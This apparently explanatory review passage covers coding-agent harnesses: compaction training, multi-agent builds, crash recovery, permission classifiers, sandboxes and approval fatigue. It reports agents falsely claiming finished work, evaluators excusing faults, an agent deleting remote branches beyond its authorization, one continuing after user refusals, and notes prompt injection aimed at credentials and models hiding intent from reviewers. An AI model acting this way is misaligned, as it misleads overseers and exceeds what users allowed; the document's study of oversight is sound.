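The smaller gains are uncertain. The 0.6-point gain in Qwen Code amounts to three bugs out of 500, and the 95% interval for the gain in Claude Code is about −1 to 11 points if we treat the runs as independent. Pi has only four tools, but it matched the model's own harness before training and had the highest score afterwards. Xu and colleagues did not test the trained models outside their training harnesses, so the experiment does not show whether a model trained in Codex also improves in Pi.

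### Does training in several harnesses remove the dependence?

Many developers now mix harnesses in training so that a model doesn't become tied to one. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes coding models that first learned from recorded runs in OpenHands, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, with the harnesses' planning, reminders and compaction intact. The models then underwent reinforcement learning in the same harness that customers use. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) rejects the use of production harnesses in reinforcement learning because their safeguards and many instructions steer the model too much. Its developers instead built varied small harnesses from one minimal loop.

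Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in a controlled experiment in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* and found little benefit. They trained Qwen3-8B on 5,543 recorded runs from Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent. One version of the training compared each run only with runs in the same harness, and the other compared it with all runs on the same task. The second version can learn from a task whose runs all succeed in one harness and all fail in another, but it may learn habits that suit only the successful harness.

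On SWE-bench Verified, the two versions improved by an average of 0.48 and 0.77 points in the four training harnesses. In a minimal ReAct loop that neither had trained in, they changed by −0.03 and +0.13 points. None of these changes was clearly different from zero. Average success ranged from 2.1% in Aider to 9.3% in OpenHands.

*OpenForgeRL*, in contrast, reports that gains carried over to unfamiliar harnesses. The results may not conflict, because the training by Le and colleagues hardly improved the model anywhere and so left little to transfer. They also trained mostly on fixed recordings, which don't let a model try out what it has just learned. But training in varied harnesses doesn't guarantee similar scores across them. According to Le and colleagues, Kimi K3's developers varied the harness during training, yet the model's scores still differed widely between harnesses in the comparison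 described earlier, though partly because of connection errors.

### Learning to work across context windows

Compaction is the clearest example of a harness feature becoming a skill of the model. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced the company's first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction. OpenAI had seen the model work on a task for more than 24 hours, and recommended it only for Codex and similar environments.

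A model trained for Codex can still do better in another harness. METR estimated one such model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's usual harness, but at under an hour in Codex. A simple loop with automatic compaction also seemed to do worse than METR's harness. The task sets were not identical, and METR suspects that Codex suits a different style of work from the one its tests involve.

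*Training Composer for longer horizons* (Cassano and Rush) explains that Cursor's coding model writes summaries of its own context during reinforcement learning, which lets it learn from runs much longer than its context window. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method in detail. When fewer than 10,240 tokens of the window remain, the harness prompts the model for a summary and starts a new context with that summary and the last two turns. The final reward applies to the tokens in the summary as well as to the actions. A summary that leaves out a crucial file path tends to lead to failure, so training makes such summaries less likely.

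The quality of these summaries affects how often the agent succeeds. When Li, Hou and colleagues kept the agent fixed and had different models write its summaries, success on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. They also trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without compaction, then tested each version with and without it on the same tasks.

| Training of GLM-4.5-Air | Tested with compaction (80,000-token window) | Tested in one 160,000-token window |
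|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 59.8% | 59.5% |
| Without compaction | 62.8% | 64.0% |
| With compaction | 66.4% | 61.8% |

Each trained model did best under the conditions it was trained in. Testing only the model trained without compaction would suggest that compaction slightly hurts performance, while testing only the one trained with it would show a clear benefit. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, however, the model trained with compaction led under both conditions.

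Training the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash without compaction reversed the effect of compaction on its success rate. Compaction raised the original model's rate from 47.3% to 50.5%, but lowered the trained model's rate from 52.5% to 48.2%. The effect did not reverse for GLM-4.5-Air.

The developers of GLM-5.2 used this method to train it. GLM-5.2 is also the main model in the Malena experiments, where its medal rate was only modestly lower with repeated compaction. Its training may explain why the drop was not larger, and a model without that training might do worse in the same harness.

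The final reward is still a blunt signal for a summary written hundreds of steps earlier. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, add a more direct one. After each compaction, they compare the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens when it sees the summary with those it would give if it still had the full history *h*. The distortion is

*D* = Σ KL( *π*(· | summary, *s*) ‖ *π*(· | *h*, *s*) )

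Here *s* is everything since the compaction, the sum runs over the tokens of the model's later actions, and KL measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, with zero meaning they match. Training rewards task success and penalizes *D* in two ways: it favors better summaries, and it pulls the later actions toward those the full history would have produced. With Qwen3.5-4B and a 32,000-token window, this method beat training on task success alone by 4.6 points on a research benchmark and 4.3 on SWE-bench Verified.

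In both methods, the trained model decides what to keep during compaction, but the harness still decides when to compact. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that models given only a summarizing tool often use it at unhelpful moments or hardly at all, and that they do better when also given a rubric for deciding when to summarize.

Developers are already moving away from repeated summaries. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it said the model can keep notes across context windows in Codex, because each compaction may drop details such as why a fix failed. These notes resemble the written handoffs that developers used before, but the model now maintains them as it works.

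### What a minimal loop inherits from training

A finished model's training can affect its results in any harness comparison, including a comparison with a bare loop. For example, GPT-6 Astra sets time limits on most of its shell commands in Pi, and it may have learned to do this in Codex, which lets the model set such limits in its tool calls. If so, its good results in Pi show that the loop doesn't need a default time limit for this model, but they don't show that the model could have learned to manage without such a control.

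This matters less to someone choosing a harness for an existing model, whose habits are already trained in. They can remove a check that the model reliably performs by itself. For a developer training the next model, removing the same check from the training harness might encourage the model to do the checking, or it might remove the feedback from which the model would have learned. Scores from finished models can't show which of these would happen.

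The informative experiment is to train copies of one model in different harnesses and test every copy in all of them. Kim and colleagues did part of this with models of three and seven billion parameters, and their main experiments took about 1,800 H200 GPU-hours. Outsiders cannot run this experiment on Claude or GPT models because they don't have the weights or the training harnesses.

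## What builders report from runs lasting hours or days

Few of the controlled experiments ran an agent for more than a day, and most used tasks that a program could score. Developers who build products with agents have tried longer runs on work that is harder to grade, such as a complete application with a usable interface. Their accounts are usually based on one or two runs, and the person who built the harness usually judges the result. But some accounts follow a harness across several models and describe what happened when its developers removed a part. Anthropic has published the most detailed series of these accounts.

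### Carrying work from one session to the next

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 could not build a production-quality web application from a short prompt such as "build a clone of claude.ai", even in a loop with compaction. Early in a project, the model tried to build everything at once and ran out of context in the middle of a feature. In the next session, it had to guess what the half-finished code was for. Later in a project, the model would start a new session, see that some features worked, and declare the job done.

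Anthropic's solution was to give the first session a different prompt from the rest. This first session, the "initializer agent", wrote a script for starting the application, a progress file, an initial Git commit and a list of features. For the claude.ai clone, the list had more than 200 entries, all marked as failing. An entry looked roughly like this:

```
{
  "description": "Renaming a chat changes its title in the sidebar",
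  "steps": ["Open a chat", "Rename it", "Reload", "Check the sidebar"],
  "passes": false
}
```

*How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026), a talk by two Anthropic engineers, describes the routine for every later session. The agent began with an empty context window, read the progress file, started the application and ran a quick test to confirm it still worked. It then chose one failing feature, built it and tested it in a browser. If the feature worked, the agent committed the code and marked its entry as passing. The harness started new sessions until no failing entries remained.

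The list addresses both failures because it limits what one session attempts and shows later sessions what is missing. But the agent that built a feature also decided whether it passed. Another drawback, according to Wilson, is that hundreds of entries were fixed at the start, so later sessions had to carry out any mistaken design decisions among them.

### A planner, a generator and an evaluator

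In March 2026, Anthropic published *Harness design for long-running application development*, in which Prithvi Rajasekaran describes a harness with three agents. The planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a product specification but left most technical details open, since an early mistake could spread through everything built on it. The generator wrote the application one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. The evaluator then clicked through the running application as a user would and tested the server and database. If any of its ratings fell below a fixed minimum, the sprint failed and the generator received a list of faults.

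Before writing code for each sprint, the generator wrote a file proposing what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on a "sprint contract". The contract for one sprint, on a game level editor, had 27 criteria. Agreeing on the tests first makes it harder for the agents to fit the tests to existing code.

Rajasekaran separated the two roles because agents tended to praise their own work. The separate evaluator was also too lenient at first. It found real faults, then explained them away and approved the work. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its prompt. The evaluator therefore came to apply his standards, and he also judged the final applications.

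He asked Opus 4.5 to make a tool for creating retro video games, once as a single agent and once in the full harness. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, and the harness took six hours and cost $200, according to yx-yan's *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*. The single agent's tool looked plausible, but the game did not respond to the keyboard because the code connecting the characters to the game engine was broken. In the harness, the planner specified 16 features over ten sprints, and the resulting game was playable, though it had faults such as a wall too high to jump over. Prabaker and Wilson add that the evaluator found an error in how the server matched web addresses, which the unit tests had missed.

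One run of each version is very little evidence. If the single agent produced a working game half the time, a failure in its only run wouldn't be surprising. Three more pairs of runs would have cost about $630, and if the harness had succeeded in all four of its runs and the single agent in none, the difference would have been statistically significant. The single agent also didn't get the same resources. For $200, Rajasekaran could have run it 22 times and kept the best game, or made it continue until the game responded to the keyboard. Any test of the game would have revealed the fault, so the result supports testing the running program more strongly than it supports using three agents.

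An earlier web design experiment by Rajasekaran shows how hard it is to isolate the evaluator's contribution. The evaluator graded pages for design quality, originality, craft and functionality, and the generator revised them over 5 to 15 rounds. Scores generally rose, though he sometimes preferred a middle version to the last. Even the first version, made before any feedback, was noticeably better than a page made without the criteria, so some of the benefit came from putting the criteria in the generator's prompt, which adds almost nothing to the cost of a run.

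### What Anthropic removed as its models improved

Rajasekaran first cut the harness back radically, but the results got worse and he could not tell which of the missing parts had mattered. He then removed one part at a time. The table compares the November harness with the two March versions.

| | November 2025 harness | March 2026, Opus 4.5 | March 2026, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | New session for each feature | One session with compaction | One session with compaction |
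| Scope | Initializer's feature list | Planner's specification | Planner's specification |
| Division of work | One feature at a time | Sprints | One continuous build |
| Checking | By the coding agent | By an evaluator after each sprint | By an evaluator after the build |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when it seemed to be nearing its context limit, a habit Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction did not stop this, so Anthropic relied on context resets. The habit largely disappeared with Opus 4.5, so the resets were the first part of the harness that Rajasekaran removed. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives the same history and calls the resets "dead weight" for the newer model.

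Prabaker and Wilson put the change later, saying in their talk that Opus 4.5 wrapped up early and that the habit disappeared with Opus 4.6. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Wilson Lin of the coding-tool company Cursor, also reports that Opus 4.5 "tends to stop earlier" than OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Lin may have seen a different habit, since he doesn't connect it with the context limit. Rajasekaran may also have been able to do without resets partly because Opus 4.5 had a planner and an evaluator by March. In November, when the same model had only a short prompt, Anthropic had found compaction insufficient. A developer is therefore safer testing for the habit than relying on the model's name.

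Sprints were removed next because Opus 4.6 could build for more than two hours without having the work divided for it, and the evaluator moved to the end of the build. The planner stayed because without it the generator started coding immediately and produced an application with fewer features. A user who writes a full specification might not need a planner.

Rajasekaran found the evaluator useful only for tasks at the limit of what the model could do reliably. Much of a build was that hard for Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.6 could do many of the same tasks reliably without the evaluator, which then added unnecessary overhead. He gives no figures for this, and the rule is hard to apply in advance because developers often learn where the limit is only by checking the work.

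The simplified harness then built a program for composing and recording music in about four hours for $124. The generator had tested the program before handing it over, but in its first review the evaluator found that users could not move clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. In its second review, it found that the record button switched on and off but captured no sound, and that users could not split clips. The specification explicitly called for several of the missing features.

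These findings support using an evaluator more strongly than the game comparison does, because they show what the same run would have delivered without one. In openJiuwen, a reminder to re-check led Kimi K3 to repeat a faulty test, whereas here a separate agent gathered new evidence by operating the program. That agent could not hear, however, and people who listened to the music thought it was poor.

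### Two weeks of work in short sessions

An agent project can last for days even if no single session does. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 copies of Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler. The harness was a Ralph loop of fresh Claude Code sessions, with no planner and no agent in charge. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000, or about $10 per session. Even if all 16 agents worked around the clock, the average session lasted less than three hours.

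The result was a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel. Carlini had tried the same project with earlier models, including Opus 4.5, whose compiler passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. A simple loop was enough for Opus 4.6, but Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the environment. He kept the test output short so it would not fill the context window. He also added an option to run only 1% or 10% of the tests, because Claude would otherwise spend hours running them.

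The agents also needed some structure to coordinate. An agent claimed a task by adding a small file with the task's name to the shared project. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. This worked while there were many separate bugs to fix. It failed on the Linux kernel because every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, to compile most of the kernel's files and Claude's compiler to compile the rest, chosen at random. If the kernel failed, the fault had to be in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and further tests could narrow it down. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

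Lin had similar problems at Cursor on a project to build a web browser, and solved them by putting more agents in charge. *Towards self-driving codebases* describes his successive designs. He began with one agent running Opus 4.5 and told it to "keep going" whenever it stopped. This manual form of forced continuation failed. The model lost track of its work and often reported success when it was far from finished.

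Lin then let agents of equal status coordinate through one shared file that they had to lock before changing. They held locks too long or forgot to release them, and 20 agents achieved about as much as two or three. Lin replaced the locks with a check that rejected conflicting changes, which was more robust, but the agents still chose small, safe tasks and avoided hard ones. Carlini's method of claiming tasks worked better, perhaps because each task had its own file, or because he used a newer model.

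In the next design, a planner wrote the plan, an executor assigned tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to continue. Lin later removed the judge and had the executor do the planning too, since agents seemed good enough at following instructions to the end. The executor then began to pause at random, do the workers' jobs itself and declare the work finished before it was. Lin thinks it had too many roles. In the final design, planners only plan, and they can appoint other planners for parts of the project. Each worker handles one task in its own copy of the code, then sends a written handoff to the planner that requested it.

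Cursor had to restore a division of roles that it had removed too soon, but it removed other parts permanently. One was an "integrator" that checked and merged all changes, removed because it had become a bottleneck with hundreds of workers. The system ran for a week without intervention, made 10 million tool calls, and peaked at about 1,000 commits per hour. But Lin wrote in January 2026 that the agents still needed periodic fresh starts to keep them from drifting. By then Cursor's harness used OpenAI models. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 did not need resets in Anthropic's own harness.

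Carlini and Lin also drew opposite lessons about checking each change. When new features kept breaking old ones, Carlini added stricter automatic tests that every commit had to pass. Lin had required every commit to be free of errors and found that a single typo could stop the whole system, because many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. He decided to tolerate a few errors and suggests a separate clean-up before release. This works only if agents fix errors faster than new code comes to depend on them. Lin says the error rate stayed low and steady, but he gives no figures.

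With so many agents, ordinary development tools can become the bottleneck. Cursor's machines spent much of their time reading and writing files as hundreds of agents compiled the same project, and Lin notes that Git relies on shared locks. By November 2026, Anthropic had replaced its version-control system with one of its own, because merges per day had grown more than tenfold and the old system had become its biggest development bottleneck.

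Outsiders can check some of this work because Carlini and Cursor published their code. The programmer Simon Willison tried the browser and then interviewed Lin for *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026). Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the compiler and was generally impressed, as Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). Checking the product can't show whether a different harness would have produced it more cheaply or more reliably.

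### Putting the checks in the code base

A small team at OpenAI spent five months building an internal product in which Codex wrote every line of code. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that the team, which started with three engineers, produced about a million lines of code and 1,500 merged changes. Single runs often lasted more than six hours. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand, but no one built a second version to check the estimate.

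The team put most of the structure in the project rather than in the agent loop, so it applied to every agent. Each part of the product had fixed layers, from data types at the bottom to the user interface at the top, and automatic checks rejected code that used a layer it was not supposed to use. The error messages included instructions for fixing the fault. Such checks leave the agent free to choose how to write the code within each layer.

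Written instructions were less successful. The team first put all its guidance in one large file, which crowded out the task, went out of date and was hard to verify. The team then replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents. When agents ignored a written rule, the team turned it into an automatic check.

The agents also copied bad patterns already in the code. For a while, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. Later they wrote down their principles and had Codex check for violations on a regular schedule and propose fixes. A stronger model might copy fewer bad patterns, but a project that grows this quickly would probably still need some regular maintenance. Anthropic also runs scheduled maintenance, with 20 to 30 agents that remove unused code and add tests every day.

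Lopopolo warns that other teams should not expect the same results without a similar investment, and that no one yet knows how coherent such a code base will remain over the years. The product is internal, so outsiders cannot inspect it. His descriptions of what failed are the most useful part of his account, because they promote Codex less than his speed figures do.

### What Claude Code's developers deleted

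Claude Code's instructions have also shrunk. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), by Thariq Shihipar, reports that the company removed over 80% of the system prompt for Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. For example, it replaced a rule to write almost no comments in code with an instruction to match the surrounding code. The old rules had prevented mistakes by earlier models, but they sometimes contradicted what the user wanted, and the newer models had to work out which instruction to follow.

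The instructions for verification and code review were only moved to separate files, which the model loads when it needs them. Shihipar also gives no scores. He explains that some early rules existed to prevent disasters such as deleted files, and an ordinary coding evaluation would rarely reveal whether such disasters have become more common.

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described his team's method at an event run by the startup investor Y Combinator in July 2026. Huxiu's *Claude Code创始人Boris Cherny：Opus 5可连续运行数周，编程正在被解决* (2026) is a Chinese version of the conversation. For each new model, the team deletes the whole prompt and restores it line by line to measure what each line contributes. It examines the tools and harness code the same way. Cherny advises users to delete their own instructions every six months and to restore one only after the model has repeatedly failed at the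 same point. Developers who simply add a fix for every mistake lack this removal step.

Cherny says that, apart from a large share for the user interface, almost all of Claude Code's remaining harness code handles safety, permissions and static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it). If so, Claude Code has lost most of the code that helped the model do its task and kept the code that limits it. In Liu and Han's tests, a year-old release of Claude Code did about as well as a current one, which fits the view that much of the removed code had stopped affecting results.

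Cherny goes further, saying that Opus 5 can work for days, weeks or even months without the `/goal` command or any other scaffolding. His example is a rewrite of Claude's desktop application in Swift. Daring Fireball's *Boris Cherny on Trying to Get Claude Code to Rewrite the Claude* (2026) quotes the prompt, which tells the model to run the old application, compare screenshots with the new one pixel by pixel, and not stop until it is done. The run was still going after a little over two weeks. This is good evidence that the model does not stop early, but not that it will succeed, since the run is unfinished. The prompt also contains a test and a stopping condition, which a harness might otherwise provide.

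Cherny also mentions an 11-day run, started by a single prompt, that rewrote a code base from the language Zig to Rust. This appears to be the rewrite of Bun, a program for running JavaScript. Fortune (2026) reports that Bun's developer used Opus 4.8 with "dynamic workflows", a Claude Code feature that coordinates many agents in parallel. Cherny told Fortune that in most Claude Code sessions another Claude now writes the prompts. A run started by a single human prompt can therefore involve a lot of control structure, even if each individual agent runs in a simple loop.

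Several of these long runs also had existing software that supplied a detailed standard for the new work. The Swift and Rust projects had a program to imitate, Carlini had GCC, and Cursor's agents had the company's own product, which they spent three weeks moving from one interface framework to another. An agent that designs something new has no such standard, and Rajasekaran's planner and sprint contracts were ways of creating one.

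All these authors work for companies that sell agents or models. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) notes that Carlini's account appeared in a week when both Anthropic and OpenAI released tools for running several agents. But the commercial interest does not favor either side of the question about harnesses, because Anthropic benefits both if customers believe that a new model needs no setup and if they pay for a harness that uses 20 times as many tokens. The authors' admissions of problems deserve more trust than their reports of success. Carlini reports that his compiler's fastest code is slower than GCC's code with all optimizations turned off, and that late fixes often broke features that had worked.

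### Surviving a crash

Long runs still need protection from server failures after developers delete instructions. Osmani's view in *Long-running Agents* is that a developer can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and a JSON file. He thinks most of what Google and Anthropic sell is the work of making such an agent recoverable, secure and observable. Anthropic's version is Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for customers.

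At first, Anthropic put everything for one agent into a single container. If the container failed, the session was lost. If it stopped responding, engineers could not easily tell whether the harness, the network or the container was at fault. They would have had to open the container to find out, but it often held a customer's data.

Anthropic then separated the harness from two other parts: the session, which is a permanent log of everything that has happened, and the sandbox, in which the agent runs code and edits files. In terms of the minimal loop, the main change is that the program records each event outside itself:

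```
history = get_session(session_id)

while true:
    reply = call_model(history, tools)
    emit_event(session_id, reply)
    history.append(reply)

    if reply.tool_calls is empty:
        return reply.text

    for call in reply.tool_calls:
        result = execute(call.name, call.input)
        emit_event(session_id, result)
        history.append(result)
```

The log is a checkpoint of the conversation after every event, so if the harness crashes, the service starts another one, which reads the log and resumes from the last event. If the sandbox fails, `execute` returns an error. The model receives this as a failed tool call and can try again in a new sandbox.

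Like any saved conversation, the log does not restore files that the agent changed. If the harness crashes after an action but before recording the result, the log has a call with no result, and the replacement harness cannot determine from it whether the action took place. Repeating the action is harmless if it only runs tests, but could send a payment twice. A developer has to make actions like payments safe to repeat, or have the harness check whether they took place.

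The log also makes compaction less risky, because the harness can retrieve anything a summary left out. Anthropic left the choice of what to put in the context window to the harness, because it could not predict what future models would need. It expects the harness to change and tries to keep only the connections between the three parts stable.

Separating the parts also made the service faster. Previously, every session had to wait for its container before the model could start. Now the harness creates a container only when the model needs one. The median wait for the first token fell by about 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by more than 90%. These measurements come from a running service, so they depend much less on the author's judgment than the verdicts on finished applications do, though Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it measured.

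The most important gain may be in security. In the single container, code written by the model ran next to the credentials for other services. An attacker who planted instructions in a web page or file that the agent read (prompt injection) only had to get the model to look up those credentials. Anthropic considered giving the agent credentials with very limited powers, but decided that this relied on assuming Claude could not do certain things with them, an assumption that would become less safe as Claude improved.

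It moved the credentials out of the sandbox's reach instead. For Git, the service uses the access token to set up the connection when it creates the sandbox, so the agent can fetch and submit code without handling the token. Credentials for many other services stay in a separate vault. The agent sends its request to an intermediary program, which fetches the credential, makes the call and returns the result, so neither the model nor the harness receives the credential.

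In his Y Combinator conversation, Cherny said Anthropic could no longer make a prompt injection work against Opus 5 when its detection systems were also running. Keeping credentials outside the sandbox still protects them if an attacker finds a new method. However, a misled agent could still misuse a service that the intermediary lets it reach, for example by submitting harmful code through its existing Git connection.

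## How people supervise agents in use

A person who supervises a minimal loop can read a single record of everything the agent has done, in order, but the loop never pauses for approval. To stop an action, the supervisor has to notice it and interrupt the program in time. A harness can wait for approval before an action, save versions of the work that the supervisor can restore, and stop at a spending limit. But the supervisor has to trust more code, and there are often several records to read because each subagent keeps its own.

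Some of that code comes from people other than the agent's developer. Zaninotto (2026) audited 246 open-source repositories for *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026*, published in September. The audit covered repositories whose maintainers call them harnesses and popular repositories that contain one. Of the 28 with the most GitHub stars, ten are standalone agents, one is an orchestrator, and 17 are collections or building blocks. Eleven of those 17 date from 2026, compared with one of the ten agents. Someone who adds two or three of these collections or building blocks to Claude Code therefore relies on code from several developers, some of it only months old.

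Split records are also common. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) analyzed almost 18,000 coding sessions that open-source developers had chosen to log publicly. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions, the agent passed at least one task to a subagent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. One interviewee said of subagents' work that "you can't really perceive that". Zechner objects to subagents for the same reason.

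A readable record helps only if people read it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67% said they check the agent's reasoning, logs or trajectory, but 42% sometimes read less of the reasoning or skip it because of time, fatigue or too much information. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that only 20% log or audit agent actions. A minimal loop's record is easier to follow than a split one, but it is still long after hundreds of tool calls.

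### A permission gate step by step

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate in detail and gives examples from the company's incident log. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. A minimal loop would run that command immediately. Auto mode replaces lines 11 to 14 of the loop with something like this:

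```
for call in reply.tool_calls:
    verdict = match_rules(call)
    if verdict is None:
        verdict = reviewer(user_messages, tool_calls, call)
    if verdict.allowed:
        result = run(call)
    else:
        result = "Blocked: " + verdict.reason
    history.append(result)
```

The harness first checks the call against fixed rules. Reading and searching files need no review, and neither do edits inside the project folder, because users can check those in version control. Users can add their own rules, but auto mode ignores very broad ones, such as one that allows every Python command, since a Python program can do almost anything. No rule covers deleting remote branches, so the harness sends the call to the reviewer.

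In manual mode, the user approves or refuses the command. In auto mode, a classifier does this instead, using a separate model call that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness withholds the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to allow something dangerous. It also withholds tool results to guard against prompt injection. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags the call, a second stage reasons about it before deciding. Here the classifier blocks the command because the request was vague and the deletion is irreversible.

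The model receives the refusal along with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. The model might then delete only local branches or ask the user which ones to remove. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the harness stops and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the run.

On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, compared with 8.5% for the first stage alone. They missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as giving more permission than it did.

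Subagents make the review harder because the main agent's instructions to a subagent look to the classifier like a user's request. Auto mode therefore checks a task before the main agent hands it over, and reviews the subagent's actions before returning its results.

A refusal can be ambiguous too. Salerno and colleagues interviewed practitioners, one of whom had refused several requests from Codex. Codex then continued with a different approach, and the user couldn't tell whether it respected the refusals. Someone who refuses access to a password file may object to that one command or to any use of the password, and a yes-or-no prompt does not record which.

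### Approval fatigue

People who see too many approval requests may stop reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently read some requests, although a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

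Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence. The testers did coding work in a test environment without knowing which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

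The testers were not working on their own projects, so people with more to lose may do better. Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests do not produce safe behavior, but notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results. A tired reviewer also seems to be a poor backup, since the testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed.

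Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found no sign that people pay more attention when they see fewer prompts. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on the ten that a model escalated, including all seven excessive ones. The third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

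The groups approved 40%, 46% and 67% of the prompts they saw for excessive actions. Participants set 114 of the 140 standing rules to "ask" rather than "allow" or "never", so the rules decided little in advance. Some of the excessive actions were mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most people approved. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment is better evidence about people's judgment than about fatigue.

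Reviewing an agent's code closely does not seem to make developers more careful about approving its actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, and the difference was not significant. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who did not. Differences in how much they used agents did not explain this gap.

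### Sandboxes and automatic reviewers

A sandbox reduces the number of requests that need a decision. The agent can run commands freely within set limits on file and network access, and the harness asks only when the agent needs to go beyond them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that this cut prompts by 84% in the company's own use. Both limits are necessary, because a compromised agent could send out private files if network access were unrestricted, or escape the sandbox and reach the network if file access were.

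A sandbox may cover less than its users expect. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but Anthropic notes that file tools, add-on servers and hooks still run directly on the user's machine. Running the whole program in a container restricts them too.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Codex combines a sandbox with an automatic reviewer. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person in manual mode. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. The agent found a safer way in four of the refused cases, and the other three led to a question for the user.

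The reviewer can only judge an agent's attempts to act outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues therefore warn that the reviewer does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, which could act inside the sandbox or make a harmful request look harmless. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users who get too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox's limits first, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them all.

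Manual prompts also lead people to weaken their own controls. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". Without a classifier, these people's commands would often run with no review. Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every request.

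Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a preview in March, and the company made it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from August 14. Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of people and projects in each group.

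### How long agents run and how often people intervene

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic timed each Claude Code turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January, then declined somewhat. Because the increase was smooth across model releases, Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause and that users may also have come to trust the agent more and give it more ambitious tasks.

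New users let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. But these figures include only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

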